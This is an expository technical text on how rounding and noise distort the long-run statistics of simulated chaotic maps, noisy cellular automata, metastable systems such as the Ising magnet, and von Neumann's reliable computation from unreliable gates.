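The generalised Bernoulli map replaces the factor 2 in the doubling map with any number β greater than 1. Its exact statistics are known, so computed statistics can be checked against them. In *A New Pathology in the Simulation of Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, Boghosian, Coveney and Wang (2019) found every cycle of the map in single precision for various values of β. They weighted each cycle by the share of starting values that lead to it. This gives the result of an infinitely long simulation from infinitely many starts, so any remaining error comes from the number format.

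They then computed the averages of x, x² and so on up to x¹⁰⁰. The largest errors were about 2.5% for β = 5/4, 14% for β = 4/3 and 7.5% for β = 3/2. For β = 3/2, the exact map has infinitely many cycles, but the computed map had only ten, the longest of which had 11,050 steps. For odd β, the errors were much smaller, though still about a hundred times larger than expected from rounding alone. For even β, all computed orbits collapsed to 0.

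Boghosian and colleagues argued that more precision was unlikely to help and that more complex simulations might have worse problems. Coveney told Physics World that even quadruple precision would make no difference (*Computational ‘pathology’ could hamper climate and fusion simulations*, 2019). In the same article, Shujun Li called the work "interesting but not surprising".

Later evidence, which Coveney helped to collect, contradicts the claim about precision for most values of β. Klöwer and colleagues found that for 1 ≤ β < 2, higher-precision formats always gave more accurate statistics, and double precision came close to the exact distribution. The square-root rule makes this plausible, because going from single to double precision should make the cycles about 23,000 times longer. The team concluded that every level of precision fails only when β is an even integer. Highfield (2026),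 in *Digital machines can't even simulate simple chaos faithfully*, nevertheless repeats the broader claim that more digits cannot remove the problem.

More digits do not guarantee a better result for every map. In Lanford's experiment, 89% of orbits collapsed to a fixed point even in double precision. Ah-Weng and Coveney found that adding one binary digit can increase the long-run error. For the logistic map with a = 4, the Wasserstein distance from the exact distribution rose from 0.016 with 23 significant binary digits to 0.097 with 24.

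### When longer runs give worse averages

Ah-Weng and Coveney also studied how these errors develop over time. If two states round to the same successor, their orbits merge and never separate again, so the number of states a simulation can still reach never increases. Even the best possible weighting of the remaining states eventually approximates the exact distribution poorly.

They followed whole distributions instead of samples of orbits, so their results contain no sampling error. For the logistic map with a = 4, they found:

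| Significant binary digits | States still reachable after 100 steps | Steps until averages from an accurate start are off by 0.01 | Smallest error from a uniform start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 (single precision) | under 1 million | 381 | 0.00048, after 95 steps |
| 11 (half precision) | 125 | 12 | 0.0047, after 14 steps |
| 4 (an 8-bit format) | 2 | 2 | 0.031, after 4 steps |

In single precision, the average over the first 95 steps was about 200 times more accurate than the average over an infinitely long run. Ah-Weng and Coveney therefore recommend many short runs instead of a few long ones. A single run of 95 steps has a large sampling error, so estimating the mean of x to within about 0.0005 would take several thousand independent runs.

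Lanford had proposed that computed averages should be most reliable when the number of steps is much larger than log N and much smaller than √N. In that range, the computed orbit has already separated from the true one, but the finite number of states does not yet matter much. The optimum of 95 steps fits this range, since single precision has about 2³⁰ numbers between 0 and 1, which makes log₂ N about 30 and √N about 33,000.

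These problems have become more relevant because demand from AI has led chip makers to favour low precision. But Ah-Weng and Coveney tested four maps with only one variable each, and they note that low-precision weather and climate models have given good results. Klöwer and colleagues found that adding variables to the Lorenz 96 system improved the statistics much more than adding digits did. They leave open how far simulations at any precision deviate from the exact continuous system.

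### Stochastic rounding

Stochastic rounding randomly rounds a number up or down to one of the two nearest available values, with probabilities that make the average result equal the original number. For example, it rounds 0.37 to 0.4 with probability 0.7 and to 0.3 with probability 0.3. This turns rounding errors into weak random noise, which can push an orbit out of a spurious cycle.

The noise from stochastic rounding disappears when a result needs no rounding, unlike the noise in the theorems of Braverman and colleagues. Stochastic rounding therefore makes no difference to the doubling map. In other maps, it can push an orbit into a cycle that the computer represents exactly, and the orbit can then never leave. The logistic map with a = 4 has two such cycles, the fixed points 0 and 3/4.

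Whether stochastic rounding helps depends on how likely an orbit is to fall into a trap. In the generalised Bernoulli map, Klöwer and colleagues found that it made single precision about as accurate as double precision. With 16-bit numbers, stochastic rounding was worse than ordinary rounding because most simulations collapsed to 0 within a few thousand steps.

Ah-Weng and Coveney saw the same reversal when β was the golden ratio, about 1.618. After 10,000 steps, the error with stochastic rounding was about 165 times smaller than with ordinary rounding when both used 24 binary digits, but 2.4 times larger when both used 11. Klöwer and colleagues expect such collapses to be rare in systems with many variables, where an orbit is very unlikely to hit a fixed point by chance.

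### Proofs with interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound, and always rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up. The exact result must then lie between the two bounds. Simply iterating a chaotic map this way soon fails, because the map stretches the intervals until they cover the whole range.

We can use the same stretching to prove that a shadow exists. For a continuous map of one variable, we place a small interval around each point of the computed orbit and check that the image of each interval covers the next one. If it always does, some true orbit passes through all the intervals in turn. In one proof based on the shadowing lemma, an orbit computed to about seven decimal digits stayed within 10⁻⁵ of a true orbit for 426,000 steps.

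A proof that a true orbit stays close to the computed one does not show that the true orbit is typical. Galatolo and colleagues obtained guaranteed statistics for expanding maps by computing the invariant measure from a table of transition probabilities and bounding all the errors. The number of cells in such a table grows exponentially with the number of variables, so scientists still rely mainly on direct simulation for large models.

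## What happens as the noise shrinks to zero

At almost every fixed noise level, a program can compute the long-run statistics of a noisy system on a bounded region. For many chaotic systems, computing these statistics at lower and lower noise levels gives closer and closer approximations to the statistics of the system without noise. In other systems, the statistics approach a limit that no program can compute, or they don't approach a limit.

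### Kolmogorov's test

An exact system can have many invariant measures, most of which nobody would observe. Andrei Kolmogorov proposed keeping only those that survive small disturbances. A zero-noise limit is any distribution that invariant measures of the noisy system approach along some sequence of noise levels falling to zero. A measure is stochastically stable if, along every such sequence, the noisy systems have invariant measures that approach it. Some authors call every zero-noise limit stochastically stable. If the map is continuous, a zero-noise limit is an invariant measure of the exact system, because a step with very little noise has almost the same effect as an exact step.

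The doubling map has infinitely many invariant measures, including the uniform distribution and one measure for each cycle. Suppose we add a small random number after each doubling and count 0 and 1 as the same point. The uniform distribution stays invariant, since random shifts around a circle do not change it, and it is now the only invariant measure. It is therefore also the limit as the noise shrinks to zero, and it describes almost every exact orbit. Rounding, by contrast, sends every computed orbit to 0.

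Vanishing noise can also determine which of two fixed states remains in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update at once by the same local rule. Take an endless row of cells that hold 0 or 1, where each cell's next value is its own value times that of its right neighbour. The all-0 and all-1 rows are both fixed. After each update, noise replaces each cell's value, with probability ε, by a random 0 or 1. A stray 1 among 0s disappears at the next step, but a stray 0 among 1s spreads one cell to the left at every step. If the row starts with all 1s and ε = 10⁻⁴, a typical cell turns to 0 within a few hundred steps. Marsan and Sablik (2024), in *Strong stochastic stability of cellular automata*, give a bound for rules of this kind. In the long run, the probability that a window of ten cells contains a 1 is at most about 81ε, or 0.8% in this example. This bound goes to zero with ε,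 so only the all-0 state remains in the limit.

Sometimes more than one measure remains in the limit. In the map with attracting points at 1/4 and 3/4, each point gives a stable measure under uniform noise. Under Gaussian noise, the map has a single invariant measure at each noise level, and by symmetry the limit of these measures gives each attracting point probability 1/2.

### Where the limit is the right one

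Yuri Kifer proved stochastic stability for uniformly expanding maps, hyperbolic attractors and a geometric model of the Lorenz attractor. Young (1986) also studied hyperbolic attractors in *Stochastic stability of hyperbolic attractors*, using the same uniform noise as Theorem A. The limiting measure is the SRB measure (named for Yakov Sinai, David Ruelle and Rufus Bowen), which is smooth along the directions in which the map stretches. Noise blurs a distribution in every direction, but the map then stretches the blur along those directions and squeezes it in the others. For these systems, the SRB measure is also the physical measure, so the statistics approach those of typical exact orbits as the noise vanishes.

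*Fluctuations of observables in dynamical systems* (2012) cites similar proofs for some systems that stretch unevenly, including the Hénon map, a chaotic map of the plane. In *SRB Measures as Zero-noise Limits*, Cowieson and Young used noise to prove that SRB measures exist. Their theorem covers attractors with one direction of weak stretching or shrinking in addition to the strongly stretching and shrinking directions.

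If the stretching fails at even one point, the kind of noise can matter. An intermittent map stretches distances everywhere except at a fixed point, 0, where its slope is 1. A point at a small distance x from 0 moves away by an amount proportional to x^(1+α) each step, so if α = 1, a point at 0.001 needs hundreds of steps to escape. According to *Stochastic stability at the boundary of expanding maps*, if the noise adds a random number to the state, every zero-noise limit is a mixture of the SRB measure and the measure that puts probability 1 on 0. For α ≥ 1, the limit is the measure at 0, where exact orbits also spend nearly all their time. But the paper also describes a disturbance under which an intermittent map is not stable.

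Noise can also act on the rule instead of the state. Araújo's *Random Dynamical Systems* describes a model in which each step applies a map chosen at random from those close to the original. If all these maps fixed 0 with a slope slightly below 1 there, 0 would attract nearby orbits, and the measure concentrated at 0 would remain in the limit for every α. Zero-noise limits therefore need not be physical measures, and *Physical measures at the boundary of hyperbolic maps* obtains physical measures only for suitably chosen noise.

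### Why a computable sequence can have a noncomputable limit

In the automaton where 0s spread, the bound of 81ε makes the limit easy to compute. For example, taking ε = 10⁻⁵ gives an error below 0.001. Without a bound on the speed of convergence, a program may be unable to compute the limit even if it can compute every term.

For example, pick a program and let aₙ be 0 if it is still running after n steps and 1 if it has halted. Every term is easy to compute, and the sequence converges to 1 if the program halts and to 0 if it runs forever. A method that found the limit for every program would therefore solve the halting problem. If the program halts after a million steps, every term before the millionth is 0, as it would be if the program never halted. A number or distribution is called limit-computable if a program can produce approximations that converge to it, even if there is no guarantee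 of how fast they converge. The number τ from the discussion of noncomputable measures is limit-computable but not computable.

The map T of Galatolo and colleagues pushes points below τ upwards and leaves all others fixed. Adding noise to T gives a zero-noise limit that determines τ. Suppose the noise is uniform and reflects off the ends of the interval. Above τ, only the noise moves the state, spreading it evenly. Below τ, the map drives the state back up. As ε goes to zero, the long-run distribution approaches the uniform distribution between τ and 1. Its mean, (1 + τ)/2, is noncomputable, although a program can compute the mean at any given noise level.

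In the earlier example, program 3 halts in round 50 and raises τ from 0.75 to 0.875. Between these two values, the map moves points by at most 2⁻⁵² per step. At ε = 10⁻⁷, the noise outweighs this push, and the mean is about 0.875, as if program 3 never halted. The mean rises to about 0.94 only when ε falls well below 10⁻⁸. Someone who stopped at ε = 10⁻⁷ would see no sign of this rise.

### Undecidable stability

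Marsan and Sablik proved that no algorithm can determine, from the rule of any given cellular automaton, whether its all-0 state is stable under uniform noise. For each Turing machine, they built an automaton whose all-0 state is stable exactly when the machine halts.

A symbol called the star appears only through errors. It creates a widening zone in which the machine runs on a blank tape, with walls that keep out the 0s spreading outside. If the machine halts, it writes a 0 inside the zone, which spreads and destroys the zone. When two zones collide, signals compare the zones' ages and erase the older one, so new computations can replace old ones that errors have damaged.

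If the machine halts after T steps, an undisturbed zone lasts only a limited time, so the probability that a given cell lies in one is of order T²ε, which goes to zero with ε. If the machine never halts, zones keep growing until younger ones replace them. Lower noise produces fewer stars but gives each zone time to grow larger, and the two effects cancel. In the limit, a given cell has a probability of at least 7/(40C) of lying in a zone, where C is the number of symbols.

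For a machine that halts after a million steps, the 0s dominate only when ε is far below about 10⁻¹². At higher noise levels, the automaton looks much like one whose machine never halts.

### Which sets of limits are possible

An automaton can have more than one zero-noise limit. In *Characterization of the set of zero-noise limits measures of perturbed cellular automata*, Marsan and Sablik (2024) asked which sets of limits can occur, considering only distributions that look the same from every cell.

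The set of limiting distributions must be compact, meaning here that it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. If the noise varies continuously with ε, the set must also be connected, or all in one piece. If the statistics kept returning to two separate distributions as ε fell, they would cross the space in between infinitely often, and these crossings would produce further limits there.

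There is also a computational restriction, because there are only countably many cellular automata but uncountably many compact connected sets. To measure how complicated a set is, Marsan and Sablik ask whether it contains a distribution within a given distance of a given one. They then count how often the question alternates between "for every" and "there is":

| Class | Form of the question | Example |
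|---|---|---|
| Π₁ | For every n, a check succeeds | Does a program run forever? |
| Π₂ | For every n there is an m for which a check succeeds | Does a program print infinitely many outputs? |
| Π₃ | For every n there is an m such that, for every k, a check succeeds | Does a program print each number only finitely many times? |

Each class in the table contains questions harder than any in the class above it. Even a machine that could solve the halting problem could not decide every Π₂ question.

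For any computable noise, the set of zero-noise limits is at most Π₃-computable. A distribution is a zero-noise limit if, for every required accuracy and every noise level, there is a lower noise level with an invariant measure within that accuracy of the distribution. Checking that such a measure exists adds another "for every", because a program can rule out an invariant measure in a region but may need infinitely many checks to confirm one.

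A set of limits is uniformly approached if we get the same limits whichever invariant measure we pick at each noise level. There are then arbitrarily low noise levels at which all the invariant measures nearly coincide. A program can confirm in finite time that all these measures lie in a given region, so the last "for every" is no longer needed and the set is Π₂-computable.

Marsan and Sablik's main theorem shows that every compact, connected, Π₂-computable set is the set of zero-noise limits of some cellular automaton under uniform noise, so there are no further restrictions in the uniformly approached case. The set can consist of a single distribution, such as the one in which each cell is independently 1 with probability τ. In that example, the automaton's statistics converge as ε goes to zero, but no program can compute their limit.

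These complications do not arise for automata in which every configuration has a predecessor. Under uniform noise, such an automaton has only one invariant measure, in which all symbols are equally likely and the cells are independent.

### Statistics that oscillate forever

To prove the theorem, Marsan and Sablik again let rare errors start computations. Each star now creates a narrow computation zone next to a much wider display zone. The machine in the computation zone produces a list of words, and from step 2^(2ⁿ) onwards it fills the display zone with copies of word n. Since a younger construction always replaces an older one, the noise level controls how far down the list the machine gets. The average lifetime is about ½√(C/ε) steps, where C is again the number of symbols. For an automaton with 100 symbols, this gives:

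| Noise level ε | Typical lifetime in steps | Word that fills most of the display |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 5,000 | 3 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 500,000 | 4 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 5 |
| 10⁻⁴⁰ | 5 × 10²⁰ | 6 |

Errors rarely spoil the computation because its zone grows only logarithmically. At ε = 10⁻¹⁰, the zone is about 20 cells wide after 500,000 steps, so the chance that an error has occurred in it by then is at most about 0.1%. The display zone is wide enough for several errors to occur, but the rule neutralises isolated ones.

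The list of words determines the zero-noise limits. Suppose each word is a long run of 0s followed by a long run of 1s, and the share of 1s in successive words is 0, 1/2, 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0, 1/4, 1/2 and so on, changing in ever smaller steps. As ε goes to zero, the share of 1s in the whole row keeps swinging between 0 and 1. Every mixture of the all-0 and all-1 states is a zero-noise limit, but none is stable. The swings are also extremely slow. In the table, lowering the noise from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻⁴⁰ moves only one word down the list, so a series of experiments could easily seem to have converged.

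Behaviour at moderate noise can also differ from behaviour at low noise. Marsan, Sablik and Törmä (2025), in *A perturbed cellular automaton with two phase transitions for the ergodicity*, constructed an automaton whose long-run behaviour depends on its starting state at one noise level but not at any sufficiently low level. Marsan and Sablik do not know which sets of limits can occur when one limit is stable and there are others.

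### Biased noise

Uniform noise replaces a symbol with any other symbol equally often. Marsan and Sablik also studied biased noise, which favours some symbols, and found that the bias can feed information into the computation. They add a second layer of 0s and 1s that the rule never changes. Only errors alter this layer, so if an error writes a 1 with probability α, the long-run fraction of 1s is α at every noise level. The machine estimates α by counting the 1s in its zone. At lower noise levels, the zone is wider and the estimate is more accurate.

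The digits of α can then determine which words the machine displays. Marsan and Sablik built a single automaton in which an arbitrarily small change to any bias can produce any chosen compact connected set of limits on the main layer. Such a change can turn a single limit into endless oscillation. The chosen set need not be computable, because α, like the parameter of a logistic map, can have noncomputable digits.

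The machine can read much of α only when the noise is extremely weak. Estimating α to within about 0.05 takes roughly 100 cells. The zone reaches that width only after about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which requires a noise level of around 10⁻⁶⁰.

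## Noisy systems that take astronomically long to settle

The weaker the noise, the longer a system can take to reach its long-run distribution. If that takes longer than the age of the universe, the distribution is of little use for predicting the next decade, even if a program can compute it. Under Gaussian noise, for example, the map with attracting points at 1/4 and 3/4 eventually spends half its time near each. But if the noise is weak, a state near 1/4 today will almost certainly still be there tomorrow, even though the long-run distribution gives that a probability of only one half.

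### Escaping from a valley

Kramers' law gives the average time that a noisy system needs to leave such a trap. Imagine a particle in a landscape with two valleys, where V(x) is the height of the ground at x. The particle slides downhill at a speed equal to the slope, while noise pushes it about at random. Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, writes this as

dx = −V′(x) dt + √(2ε) dW,

where W is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. Here ε measures the variance of the noise, so in time t the noise alone would move the particle by about √(2εt). To reach the other valley, the particle has to climb a barrier of height ΔV.

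Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell calculated how unlikely each possible path is. The probability that the particle closely follows a path x(t) is roughly exp(−I/2ε), where

I = ½ ∫ (x′ + V′(x))² dt

is the cost of the path. Sliding downhill costs nothing, because then x′ = −V′(x). For a climb, we can rewrite the cost as

I = ½ ∫ (x′ − V′(x))² dt + 2ΔV.

The first term is never negative, so the sum is at least 2ΔV for every climb. It is smallest when the climb is the exact reverse of a slide, with x′ = V′(x). An attempt to cross the barrier therefore succeeds with probability about exp(−ΔV/ε), and the particle needs about exp(ΔV/ε) attempts on average.

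| ΔV/ε | Average number of attempts | Time at one attempt per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 × 10⁴ | 6 hours |
| 20 | 5 × 10⁸ | 15 years |
| 30 | 10¹³ | 340,000 years |
| 50 | 5 × 10²¹ | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ years |

Reducing the variance of the noise to a fifth of its value increases the average time from six hours to more than 10,000 times the age of the universe.

In 1940, Hendrik Kramers also worked out the factor in front of the exponential. In one dimension it is 2π/√(ab), where a is the curvature at the bottom of the valley and b the curvature at the top of the barrier. For V(x) = x⁴/4 − x²/2, the valleys are at −1 and 1, the barrier is 1/4 high, and the factor is about 4.4. With ε = 0.025, the particle crosses after about 98,000 units of time on average. Berglund notes that a full proof of the formula for several dimensions came only in 2004. *Generalisation of the Eyring-Kramers transition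 rate formula to irreversible diffusion processes* (2015) extends the formula to systems whose forces do not come from a landscape, and *Eyring-Kramers Law for the Underdamped Langevin Process* (2025) extends it to particles with inertia.

A system can also be slow to settle when it has no hill to climb. *Two mathematical tools to analyze metastable stochastic processes* (Lelièvre, 2012) gives the example of a particle wandering on flat ground through two rooms joined by a narrow corridor. The particle takes a long time to change rooms because it rarely finds the corridor.

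### Mixing time and spectral gap

The mixing time is the number of steps it takes, from any starting state, for the distribution of the state to come within a distance of 1/4 of the long-run distribution. Distance here means the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. After ten mixing times, the distance is below 0.001.

The spectral gap is the distance between 1 and the size of the next-largest eigenvalue of the table of one-step probabilities. The two-state system that switches with probability 0.1 has eigenvalues 1 and 0.8, so its gap is 0.2. The difference from the long-run distribution starts at 1/2, shrinks by 20% per step, and falls below 1/4 after four steps. If the system switches with probability e⁻⁵⁰, the gap is about 4 × 10⁻²² and the mixing time is about 2 × 10²¹ steps. Both versions have the same long-run distribution,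 with probability 1/2 for each state, so one cannot work out the mixing time from that distribution alone.

For larger systems, the gap still determines the mixing time fairly well. *Quasi-polynomial mixing of the 2D stochastic Ising model with "plus" boundary* (Lubetzky, Martinelli and colleagues, 2010) gives the standard bounds. Apart from constant factors, the mixing time is at least 1/gap and at most 1/gap times the logarithm of 1/π, where π is the long-run probability of the least likely state.

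A system can have steady statistics before it escapes. A distribution on a region is quasi-stationary if a state that starts with this distribution still has it at every later time, given that it has not left the region. Suppose state A leads to A or B with probability 0.5 each. State B leads to A with probability 0.5, to B with probability 0.499, and to C with probability 0.001, and the system never leaves C. The long-run distribution gives C probability 1. But after a step or two, the system is about equally likely to be in A or B, and this remains true until it reaches C, which takes about 2,000 steps on average.

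Lelièvre measures metastability by comparing how long the system takes to settle into a region's quasi-stationary distribution with how long it takes to leave the region. The region is a metastable state if the system settles much faster than it leaves.

### One bit in a magnet

The two-dimensional Ising model, a simplified magnet, is a standard example of a finite noisy memory. It is a grid of L × L spins, each +1 or −1, and its energy is the number of neighbouring pairs with opposite values. Heat flips spins at random, but flips that raise the energy are rarer. *The Ising ferromagnet as a self-correcting physical memory* (Day and Barrett, 2012) describes storing one bit by giving every spin the same value and reading it later by majority vote.

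The bit would not last long in a single row of spins. Lengthening a block of wrong spins in a row takes no energy, because the block still has only two ends. Once noise has started a block, the block can grow freely, so a longer row does not keep the bit any longer. In a grid, a block's boundary gets longer as the block grows, so small blocks tend to shrink. Below a critical temperature, this preserves the majority for a long time. At 12% below that temperature, Day and Barrett's simulated 10 × 10 grid lost its majority about once every 900 updates per spin.

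Kim and Seo (2021), in *Metastability of Ising and Potts models without external fields in large volumes*, studied the barrier for a grid whose opposite edges are joined. To get from all −1 to all +1, the region of +1s must at some point form a band around the grid. The band has two straight edges of length L, and widening it begins with a bump that adds two more disagreeing pairs, so the barrier is 2L + 2. At very low temperatures, Kim and Seo proved that the average time to cross it is about

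⅛ exp((2L + 2)β),

where β is the inverse of the temperature. For L = 10 and e^β = 10⁵, this is about 10¹⁰⁹. Adding one row and one column multiplies it by 10¹⁰.

Closer to the critical temperature, the lifetime grows more slowly with L but still exponentially. A grid can change its majority only by passing through states with about as many +1s as −1s. Martinelli and Toninelli (2009), in *On the mixing time of the 2D stochastic Ising model*, explain that the probability of these states falls exponentially with L, at a rate set by the surface tension, which is the free energy per unit length of a boundary between the two phases. At 12% below the critical temperature, the surface tension from Lars Onsager's exact solution implies that every ten extra spins on a side multiply the lifetime by about ten. The exponential factor is then about 10¹⁰ for L = 100 and 10⁹⁹ for L = 1,000. Day and Barrett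 fitted lifetimes that grow exponentially with the number of spins rather than with L, but their largest grid was 20 × 20. In d dimensions, the lifetime is exponential in L to the power d − 1.

Every finite grid still loses the bit eventually, and only an infinite grid can keep its majority forever. Each spin always has some chance of flipping, so sooner or later a series of unlikely flips carries a finite grid over the barrier, and in the long run both majorities are equally likely.

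The lifetime also stops growing with L if the noise favours one value. If each +1 lowers the energy by 0.1, a square of +1s with side s changes the energy by 4s − 0.1s², which peaks at 40 when s = 20. Larger squares keep growing, so the barrier is about 40 however large the grid is.

### Long computations before the first error

A machine that can hold its state for a very long time can also compute for a very long time. For example, a machine might have 70 bits of memory and a reversible rule, under which every state has exactly one predecessor. (With some extra memory, one can make any computation reversible.) At each step, noise has probability e⁻⁵⁰ of replacing the whole memory with random bits. In the long run, all 2⁷⁰ states are equally likely, whichever reversible rule the machine uses.

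However, the machine runs for about 5 × 10²¹ steps on average between errors, and 2⁷⁰ is only about 1.2 × 10²¹. It has about an 80% chance of completing 2⁷⁰ steps without an error, which is enough for any computation that fits in its memory. To predict its state during this period, we have to know the result of the computation. If we let the memory grow and keep the error probability well below 1 divided by the number of states, prediction becomes as hard as any problem in PSPACE, although the steady state is still trivial.

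The noisy map that Braverman and colleagues used to prove their lower bound on memory also computes between rare errors. In the first version of the map, the probability of an error at each step is only about 10⁻⁶³² for a machine with ten bits. Because the map restarts, the answer can also be read from its steady state, whereas in the reversible machine it can be read only from the transient, the behaviour before the system settles.

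A long transient can be easy to predict. A cold magnet can stay magnetised for billions of years, and the forecast is simply that nothing will change. Slow mixing gives a system time for a long computation, but the system's rule determines whether it performs one.

### Comparing the mixing time with the horizon

In a system that mixes fast, the steady state is the right forecast for all but the near future. More than ten mixing times ahead, the probability of any event is within 0.1 percentage points of its long-run value, whatever the present state. A computation now under way in the system therefore has no noticeable effect on the forecast.

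Above the critical temperature, the Ising grid mixes in time proportional to log L. Below it, surrounding the grid with spins fixed at +1 speeds up mixing, because the boundary of a region of −1s then moves inwards until the region disappears. Physicists had long predicted that mixing then takes about L² units of time, but the proven bounds were much larger. Martinelli and Toninelli reduced the bound to exp(L^δ) for any positive δ at low enough temperatures, and Lubetzky and colleagues reduced it to L^(c log L) for some constant c. In *Polynomial mixing for 2D Ising with plus boundary conditions*, Ganguly and Gheissari (2026) proved that the time is at most a fixed power of L. For L = 1,000, the predicted time is about a million units, compared with about 10⁹⁹ for a grid with free edges at 12% below the critical temperature.

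For a system with metastable states, the best forecast depends on the horizon:

| Horizon | Best forecast |
|---|---|
| Shorter than the time to settle within the present metastable state | Simulation from the present state |
| Longer than that, but much shorter than the escape time | Quasi-stationary distribution of the present metastable state |
| Similar to the escape time | Probability of each metastable state, from the escape rates |
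| Much longer than the mixing time | Long-run distribution |

A particle that settles in its valley within minutes but takes 340,000 years to escape will almost certainly be in the same valley in ten years. In a billion years, it could be in either valley. The reversible machine does not settle before its first error, so for about 5 × 10²¹ steps the only general way to predict its state is to simulate it.

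It can be hard to tell which row applies, because a simulation that has spent all its time in one valley looks as if it had settled. Metastable states can also contain further traps. In *Low-temperature Ising dynamics with random initializations*, Gheissari and Sinclair (2021) describe a grid of mostly +1s with a broad band of −1s. In three or more dimensions, they expect the band to last for an exponentially long time, even though most of the grid stays +1 throughout.

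### Forecasting rare escapes

Once forecasters know the metastable states, they can often predict how likely an escape is without waiting for one. When the noise is weak, the waiting time is close to exponentially distributed, so the chance of escape in the next year barely depends on how long the system has already stayed. If the average escape time is 1,000 years, the chance of an escape within ten years is about 1%.

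Kramers' formula gives the average escape time from the height and shape of the barrier, but the result is very sensitive to errors in the inputs. If ΔV/ε is 50 and is estimated 10% too high, the predicted time is about 150 times too long.

A metastable state may have several exits, each with its own escape rate. *Mathematical foundations of Accelerated Molecular Dynamics methods* (2018) describes how chemists replace the full motion with a series of jumps. For each jump, a simulation draws a random waiting time from a distribution set by the sum of the rates, then chooses an exit with probability proportional to its rate. If two passes have the same shape but barriers of 10ε and 12ε, about 88% of escapes go through the lower one. *Exit event from a metastable state and Eyring-Kramers law* (2018) gives explicit error bounds for this kind of model under certain conditions on the landscape.

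If no formula applies, a forecaster can run many copies of the system in parallel. If the copies start from the quasi-stationary distribution, the waiting time is exponential, so the first escape among 1,000 copies comes 1,000 times sooner on average. The total amount of computing stays the same. An escape that takes 5 × 10²¹ steps would take a million processors, each doing a billion steps per second, about two months.

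Biased simulation reduces the total computation. Lelièvre describes a method in which the user picks a coordinate that distinguishes the metastable states, such as the particle's position between the valleys. As the program runs, it estimates the force pulling the system back to places it has already visited and cancels it, so the particle crosses the barrier easily. The program then reweights the results to recover the true long-run probabilities. The bias changes when crossings happen, so these results do not directly show when the real system will escape.

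Choosing the starting state well can also help. Gheissari and Sinclair proved that if a simulation of the cold two-dimensional magnet starts from all +1 or all −1 with equal probability, it approaches the steady state in a time that grows only slightly faster than the number of spins. From the worst starting state, it takes exponentially long. This shortcut works because the two phases are known in advance, and it does not predict when a particular magnet will flip.

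All these methods require some knowledge of the barriers or the metastable states, which can be hard to obtain. Suppose a noisy machine keeps a particle in a valley and removes the barrier if its program halts. The escape time then depends on whether and when the program halts, which in general one can find out only by running the program.

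## Reliable computation from unreliable parts

The reversible machine in the previous section could finish a long computation only because its errors were rare. A machine whose parts fail more often has to correct errors as it runs. Von Neumann (1952) showed how to build such a machine in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, a set of lectures published in 1956. He studied networks of simple components, now usually called gates. Each gate takes a few bits and outputs one, which is wrong with probability ε.

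Without correction, noise soon destroys a single stored bit. Suppose a gate repeatedly feeds its output back into itself and errs 1% of the time. After 100 steps, the bit is correct with probability 0.57, and after 500 steps it is hardly better than a coin toss.

### Taking a vote

Suppose three copies of a device compute the same bit, each is wrong with probability p, and their errors are independent. A perfect voter then takes the majority. The result is wrong if exactly two copies are wrong, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), or if all three are, which has probability p³. The total is

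3p² − 2p³.

If three copies each err independently with probability p = 0.01, their majority vote is wrong with probability about 0.0003. With nine copies, we can take a vote within each group of three and then a vote among the three results, which lowers the error to about 3 × 10⁻⁷. A third level, with 27 copies, lowers it to about 2 × 10⁻¹³. Each added level triples the number of copies and roughly squares the error.

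A real voter is also a component that can fail. If it errs with probability ε, the result is wrong when the voter works and the majority is wrong, or when the voter fails and the majority is right. The new error probability is therefore

f(p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3p² − 2p³).

This can never be less than ε. Whether repeated votes keep the error low depends on how often the voters fail, as in this example where 20% of the bits are wrong at the start:

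| Rounds of voting | Error if voters fail 1% of the time | Error if voters fail 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.112 | 0.262 |
| 2 | 0.044 | 0.302 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.331 |
| 4 | 0.0107 | 0.354 |
| Many | 0.0103 | 0.500 |

The boundary between these two outcomes is at ε = 1/6. A bit with error probability 1/2 carries no information, and f leaves this value unchanged. Whether f moves nearby values away from 1/2 or towards it depends on its slope there. The slope of f is (1 − 2ε)(6p − 6p²), which equals 1.5(1 − 2ε) at p = 1/2. If this is greater than 1, a value slightly below 1/2 moves further down, so voting makes a barely reliable bit more reliable. This requires 1 − 2ε > 2/3, or ε < 1/6. The curve of f bends upwards to the left of 1/2, so if ε is 1/6 or more, it lies above the line f(p) = p there, and every vote makes the bit less reliable, whatever its error was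 before.

Below the threshold, the error settles at the value where f(p) = p, which is

½(1 − √((1 − 6ε)/(1 − 2ε))).

When ε = 0.01, the error settles at 0.0103, nearly all of which comes from the last voter. Voting is much less effective closer to the threshold, and when ε = 0.16 the error settles at 0.38.

### From storing bits to computing with them

Voting preserves bits, but a computer also has to combine them. A computing gate's inputs can differ even when all are correct, so the gate cannot use one to correct another, and their errors add up. Von Neumann therefore alternated computing steps with votes. In his simplest design, including the computing steps lowers the tolerable failure rate from 1/6, the limit for voting alone, to 0.0073. The design also needs three copies of everything that came before each step, so a computation 160 steps deep would take about 2 × 10⁷⁶ components.

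His second design, called multiplexing, needs far fewer parts. It replaces each wire with a bundle of N wires that should all carry the same bit. A bundle counts as 1 if at least 93% of its wires carry a 1, and as 0 if at most 7% do. Anything in between counts as a malfunction. N parallel gates replace each original gate, and a restoring stage then reduces the share of wrong wires.

Von Neumann calculated that if gates fail 0.5% of the time, an operation on bundles of 1,000 wires malfunctions with a probability of about 3%. The probability falls to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ with 10,000 wires per bundle and about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ with 20,000. He applied this to a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each switching every 5 microseconds, which performs about 1.4 × 10¹³ operations in eight hours. It would need bundles of 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors, and bundles 25% larger would make it 1,600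 times more reliable. He concluded that the method was impractical with the technology of the time but might be practical with much smaller components, like those of the nervous system.

### The price of reliability

The probability of a malfunction falls exponentially with N, so N needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of operations. Roland Dobrushin and Sergei Ortyukov later proved rigorously that this is enough. If the gates are sufficiently reliable, a circuit of order L log L noisy gates can replace any circuit of L perfect gates.

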